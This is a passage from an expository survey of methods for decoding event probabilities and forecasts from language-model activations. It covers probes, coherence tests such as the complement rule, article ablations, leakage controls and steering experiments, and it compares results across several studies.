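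The same experiments show that a model can give different answers depending on how it is asked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of heads as the next word followed the record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully, but barely responded to a stated rate (0.01). When the model was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, its answer followed the stated rate and barely changed with the record (0.02). A probe trained on observed tosses might be decoding the model's prediction of the next word, and might then fail when the text states an urn's contents.

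The word a model is about to produce can be a very poor guide to a known probability. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to simulate a coin flip and a die roll, with five samples for each of two prompts. Both models answered "heads" for every flip and "4" for every roll. Ten fair flips would all match only about once in 500 tries. On such a prompt, a probe that read the upcoming word would return nearly 1 for heads, although the correct probability is 0.5.

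### Recovering a whole distribution

Many forecasting questions are about whether a number will exceed a threshold. A model's predictions for a share price imply a probability for every threshold. For example, if a quarter of the predictions are above 42, the implied probability that the price will exceed 42 is 25%.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* tests whether a probe can recover a model's numerical predictions before the model writes any digits. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers and sampled its prediction of the next number 100 times. They then trained small neural networks to predict seven quantiles of those samples from the activations at the last token. On artificial series, the probe's 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53% of the model's samples, and its 90% intervals contained about 91%. The readout therefore responds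 to the input by degrees, and makes much finer distinctions than likely versus unlikely.

The probe's intervals were less reliable on kinds of data it had not been trained on. On real series, such as numbers of airline passengers, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when the training data included the same collections. Coverage fell to 82.1% for collections the probe had never seen, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

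A probe could get the width of the distribution right from the input alone, because erratic series lead to more varied predictions. There is evidence against such a shortcut for the centre of the distribution, where the probe's squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for the average of the series and 0.087 for its last value. The width needs a similar comparison, for example with the same kind of network trained on the raw numbers. This comparison matters more here than for a linear probe, because a network with hidden layers can calculate how erratic a series is.

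### Rules that link one readout to another

For most events nobody knows the correct probability, but the probabilities of related events still constrain each other. An event and its complement have to satisfy

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

If the readout is 0.30 for "The bank will cut its rate in September" and 0.60 for "The bank will not cut its rate in September", at least one is wrong. A broader event also can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes. A cut by December has to be at least as likely as a cut by September, and a cut of any size at least as likely as a cut of half a point.

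A probe can pass these tests without reading event probability. One that always returned 0.5 would satisfy the complement rule, but testing three exclusive outcomes (a cut, a rise and no change) would reveal the problem, because its readouts would sum to 1.5 rather than 1. A probe that tracks text probability would often pass the narrower-event test, because narrower events usually take more words to describe and added words lower the probability of the text. It's better to compare phrases of equal length, such as "more than 10" and "more than 15", or to use a longer sentence for the broader event, such as "The bank will cut its rate or leave it unchanged".

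The complement rule has a more general weakness. Suppose a feature f has some value for one sentence of each pair and exactly the opposite value for the other. Then

sigmoid(f) + sigmoid(−f) = 1,

whatever f represents. A probe that detected only the word "not" could return 0.88 without it and 0.12 with it, and every pair would sum to 1.

Researchers who decode truth have already debated whether coherent readouts are enough to identify it. Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels by requiring its readouts for a statement and its negation to sum to 1, with a second term to keep it from returning 0.5 for both. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the criticism of this method. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any such probe, an arbitrary probe exists with the same training loss. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that coherence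 can't single out truth, because other properties, such as how many people believe a statement, may also satisfy the sum-to-1 rule.

The way a study processes its readouts can also make a test of the complement rule meaningless. Schouten and colleagues combine the readouts for a statement and its negation into a single number, ½(1 + p(statement) − p(negation)). Applying this formula to the negation gives exactly one minus the result for the statement, even if the probe's weights are random. Combining the readouts is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but the test has to use the original ones.

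### Building the complement rule into a probe

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) imposed the complement rule during training and then compared the readouts from Gemma 2 9B with known probabilities. They trained on 1,728 questions about dice, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, each paired with its complement ("a number other than 5"). They tested on another 480 pairs, which used combinations of dice absent from training.

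Their method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each activation vector into a few numbers, here ten, and reconstructs the vector from them. Training alternates between two tasks:

1. Compress the activations for a question and reconstruct them.
2. Compress the activations for a question, reverse the sign of the first number, z, and reconstruct the activations for the complementary question.

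The second task encourages the network to put whatever distinguishes an event from its complement into z. Zhu and colleagues interpret z as log-odds, up to a fixed scale, and convert it with the sigmoid function. The network never sees the true chances. These are the results on the test set:

| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Correlation with true chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
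| Asking Gemma for a number | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Gemma's numbers, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder with both tasks | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder with the first task only | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |
| Linear probe trained on true log-odds | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The small distance of 0.038 shows that the network can recognise the complement of a question about unfamiliar dice. This result isn't independent evidence that z is a probability, because the training imposed the rule. Dividing each of Gemma's stated numbers by the sum for its pair gives even better coherence without a probe.

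The correlation of 0.73 with the true chances is better evidence, because the training did not require it. But Gemma's stated numbers correlate equally well with the true chances, and they correlate at 0.90 with the recovered ones. The simplest reading is that z encodes roughly the number Gemma would have output. Asking Gemma about both events in one prompt and letting it reason gave a higher correlation (0.81) and sums that were almost always 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced the average distance from 0.24 to 0.07, while the correlation with the true chances stayed at about 0.65.

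Training also can't determine which end of z means "likely", because reversing the sign of z for every question leaves both tasks exactly as easy. On the training questions, readouts from layer 19 were slightly more coherent than those from the last layer (0.020 against 0.023), but their correlation with the true chances was −0.79 instead of 0.83, so they satisfied the complement rule while ranking events largely in reverse. Fixing the direction requires at least one event with a known chance.

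Wording could also account for part of the correlation. With the dice in this study, the chance of an exact result is never above one in three, so "other than" always describes the more likely event. A probe that returned 0.1 for exact results and 0.9 for "other than" would be coherent, and its readouts would correlate strongly with the true chances on those questions. Calculating the correlation separately for each type of question, such as those containing "greater than", would remove this effect.

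The linear probe was almost perfect on the training questions and worse than useless on the new dice. This isn't good evidence that the activations lack a linear representation of the chances. Gemma's activation vector has 3,584 entries and the training set has only 3,456 questions, including complements, so an unrestricted linear fit can match every training target exactly. Penalising large weights might have given a very different result.

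### Removing and adding news articles

Evidence about real events should also move a readout by a consistent amount. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a rate cut is coming as if it isn't. It should raise a 50% chance to 80% and a 20% chance to 50%. The increases in probability differ, but both add log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds. In a linear probe, the log-odds are the weighted sum w·h + b before the sigmoid, so adding the report should raise that sum by about 1.39 in both cases, and removing it should lower the sum by the same amount.

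The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues comes close to this experiment, but their probes predict whether the model's answer is correct, not whether a given event will happen. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions in a few words. One question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will first appear in court, and the answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. Most prompts include five news articles. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and its confidence in that answer.

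On 302 questions with ten answers each, the best probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly equal AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had the lower calibration error (0.044 against 0.093). The model was overconfident at the top of the scale, where answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were correct 70% of the time. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the stated confidence had no such correction. Converting each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level, such as 0.93 to 0.70, could improve calibration without any new information. Sarfati and colleagues applied a correction of this kind in a separate test on mathematics, and for one of two models the corrected confidence was better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe's lower calibration error is useful to someone who needs reliable confidence estimates, but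 it isn't evidence that the activations hold a better forecast than the model states.

They then removed one article at a time from the evidence for 354 questions and compared the forecasting model's average stated confidence over three answers with and without the article. Confidence changed by more than 0.05 in 460 of the 1,303 pairs, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. For 489 questions, they instead added a misleading article written by another language model. The forecasting model openly relied on the false article in 81% of questions and relied on it without mentioning it in only 12 questions.

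Across all 1,792 edits, the size of the change in a second probe's readout had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in stated confidence. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the readout still moved by 0.065 on average, and in the same direction as stated confidence 78.5% of the time. The readout therefore responds to evidence, even when the model's written reasoning doesn't change. However, the 0.565 correlation pools removals with additions of false articles. If the additions moved both numbers more than the removals did, part of the correlation would come from that difference.

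Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the probe tracks event probability. Suppose a false article changes the model's answer from Westminster to another court, and the model is 70% confident both times. A correctness readout could stay the same, even though the model's probability for Westminster has fallen from 70% to at most 30%. Asking a yes/no question about Westminster would avoid this problem by keeping the event fixed.

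The false articles could also help separate correctness from confidence. When an article shifts the model's answer towards a false claim, the model's confidence may rise even though its answer is now more likely to be wrong. A probe that tracks correctness should then give a lower readout. If the readout rises with the stated confidence instead, the probe is tracking confidence.

### Could the probe be reading whether the answer is in the prompt?

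Probes in the same study reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The activations there are identical for all ten answers to a question, so the readout can't separate that question's correct answers from its wrong ones. Nearly all of the score must come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

A question is much easier when the articles mention the correct answer. Sarfati and colleagues used another language model to check for this, and found that the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the answer, depending on the set of questions, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could detect that an article names a court at all, even though it can't identify which court is correct.

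By a rough calculation, prompts that contain the answer could account for about half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Suppose 12% of prompts contain the answer, and accuracy is 90% on those prompts and 30% on the others. Overall accuracy is then about 37%, which matches the forecaster's. Prompts containing the answer would produce 29% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained the answer would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The rest of the real probe's advantage has to come from something else, which might be the model's assessment of the evidence or another sign that a question is easy.

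Scoring the probe only on questions whose articles don't mention the answer would remove this shortcut. The removal experiment offers another check when the removed article provides evidence without naming any candidate. Removing the one article that names the court is less informative, because that should lower both confidence and readout whatever the probe is reading. One could also add an article that mentions Westminster Magistrates' Court for an irrelevant reason, such as repairs to its roof. A probe that detects names would respond to it, but the forecast shouldn't change much.

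Sarfati and colleagues report leakage controls, but for a different leak. Their probes read the model's reasoning up to the final answer, and the reasoning sometimes contains a draft of that answer or of the stated confidence. They checked this with two other models:

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of probe, all answers | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC of stated confidence, all answers | 0.669 | 0.691 |
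| Answers left after removing leaks | 423 of 2,960 | 1,747 of 2,960 |
| Probe's advantage on those answers | 0.055 | 0.110 |
| 95% interval for that advantage | −0.006 to 0.111 | 0.069 to 0.149 |

The probe still ranks answers better than stated confidence does for GLM-4.5-Air, but its remaining advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash could be zero. The articles stay in the prompt for both models, so the probe could still be detecting whether they contain the answer.

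### Evidence that should make no difference

A readout that changes when an article is added may be responding to added text of any kind. Schouten and colleagues tested this with probes for truth. Each item has one or more premises, such as "December is during the winter for New York", followed by a hypothesis, such as that New York's shortest day is in June. They compared the readout for the hypothesis across four conditions: real premises, no premises, unrelated premises, and premises with the words replaced by random characters.

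In Llama 2 7B, one difference-vector probe gave hypotheses an average readout of about 0.49 without premises. Supporting premises raised it to 0.71 and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.31, the directions expected of a probability. But unrelated premises moved the readout 79% as far as relevant ones, and random characters moved it 68% as far. For logistic regression, random characters had as much effect as relevant premises. These probes were trained on hypotheses alone. Training on items with premises reduced the problem, but in the best difference-vector probe, unrelated premises still had 61% of the effect of relevant ones, and random characters had 51%.

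The same control would strengthen the experiments with news articles. If replacing an article with one about an unrelated subject moves the readout as much as removing a relevant one, the probe is probably responding to the length or format of the prompt. Testing with no evidence is also useful. On another dataset, one of the truth probes was 63% accurate even though the premises had no noticeable effect on it, because many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the hypotheses alone.

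The order in which evidence arrives often shouldn't matter either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task in which a user repeatedly chooses among three flights and the model has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration and so on. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about these preferences after every choice. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculation, and another on the user's true choices.

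Linear probes recovered the beliefs from both versions, more clearly from the first. Reordering the earlier choices didn't affect the decoded beliefs, and random choices by the user changed them roughly as they should. A count of how often the user took the cheapest flight would also be unaffected by order, so the reordering test can't distinguish a belief from a count. More accurate decoded beliefs didn't go with recommendations closer to the Bayesian ones, and finding the beliefs with a probe doesn't show whether the model was using them.

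### Steering along the decoded direction

Steering tests this by changing the activations directly. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction v to the residual stream,

h′ = h + αv,

and checks whether the model's forecast changes. The forecast should rise when α is positive, fall when it is negative, and move further as α gets larger. Random vectors of the same length should have little effect. The betting and letter-sequence experiments of Sobotka, Balcells and their colleagues used interventions of this kind to show that models use some of the probabilities that probes can decode.

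Another test is to steer one statement and read another. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations for a premise in Llama 2 13B towards "false" and then applied the probe to the hypothesis that followed. The readout fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted. The model must have combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis, because merely copying the added vector to later tokens would have moved both kinds of hypothesis in the same direction. In the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues partly changed the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations by inserting different beliefs about the user, but no single layer or token accounted for the effect.

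A probability inserted into a model's activations may lack the evidence that normally supports one. Li and colleagues took the difference between activations for coins with 75% and 25% heads and added it at the end of a record of tosses. The models' predictions shifted as intended. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the shift from a real record. A neutral passage of the same length didn't erase the inserted shift, so the new tosses caused the loss. In the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the inserted shift lasted at least as well as a real one when the researchers added it at 16 positions (40% against 29%). Presenting new evidence after steering therefore tests whether an inserted shift lasts as well as a real one, which the immediate change in the forecast can't show.

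The main difficulty with steering is that it can change how the model expresses a forecast without changing the probability it assigns to the event. Ji and colleagues found directions for verbal uncertainty that make answers sound more or less hesitant, and a probe's direction may overlap with them. If steering makes the model write 25% instead of 10%, the model may be assigning the event a higher probability, or it may be avoiding extreme numbers.

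Testing several events and their complements can distinguish these explanations. The researcher steers only the tokens that describe the event, then asks for either the probability of the event or that of its complement. In this invented example, one event starts at 10% and another at 70%:

| Effect of steering | First event | Its complement | Second event | Its complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
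| None | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| The event seems more likely (its odds double) | 18% | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| Answers become more hesitant (log-odds halve) | 25% | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| All answers become higher (all odds double) | 18% | 95% | 82% | 46% |

With only the first event and its complement, greater hesitancy looks much like a higher event probability. Including the second event distinguishes the two, because hesitancy lowers that event's probability. The complements reveal a general preference for higher numbers, which makes the answers for an event and its complement sum to more than 100%.

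A choice between bets can test the model's estimate without asking it to state a probability. The model can choose between winning a prize if the central bank cuts its rate and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 15 of the 100 balls are red. Suppose steering raises the stated chance of a cut from 10% to 18%. If the model's estimate has changed too, it should switch from the urn to the rate cut. If it keeps choosing the urn, the steering has probably changed only the number it writes.
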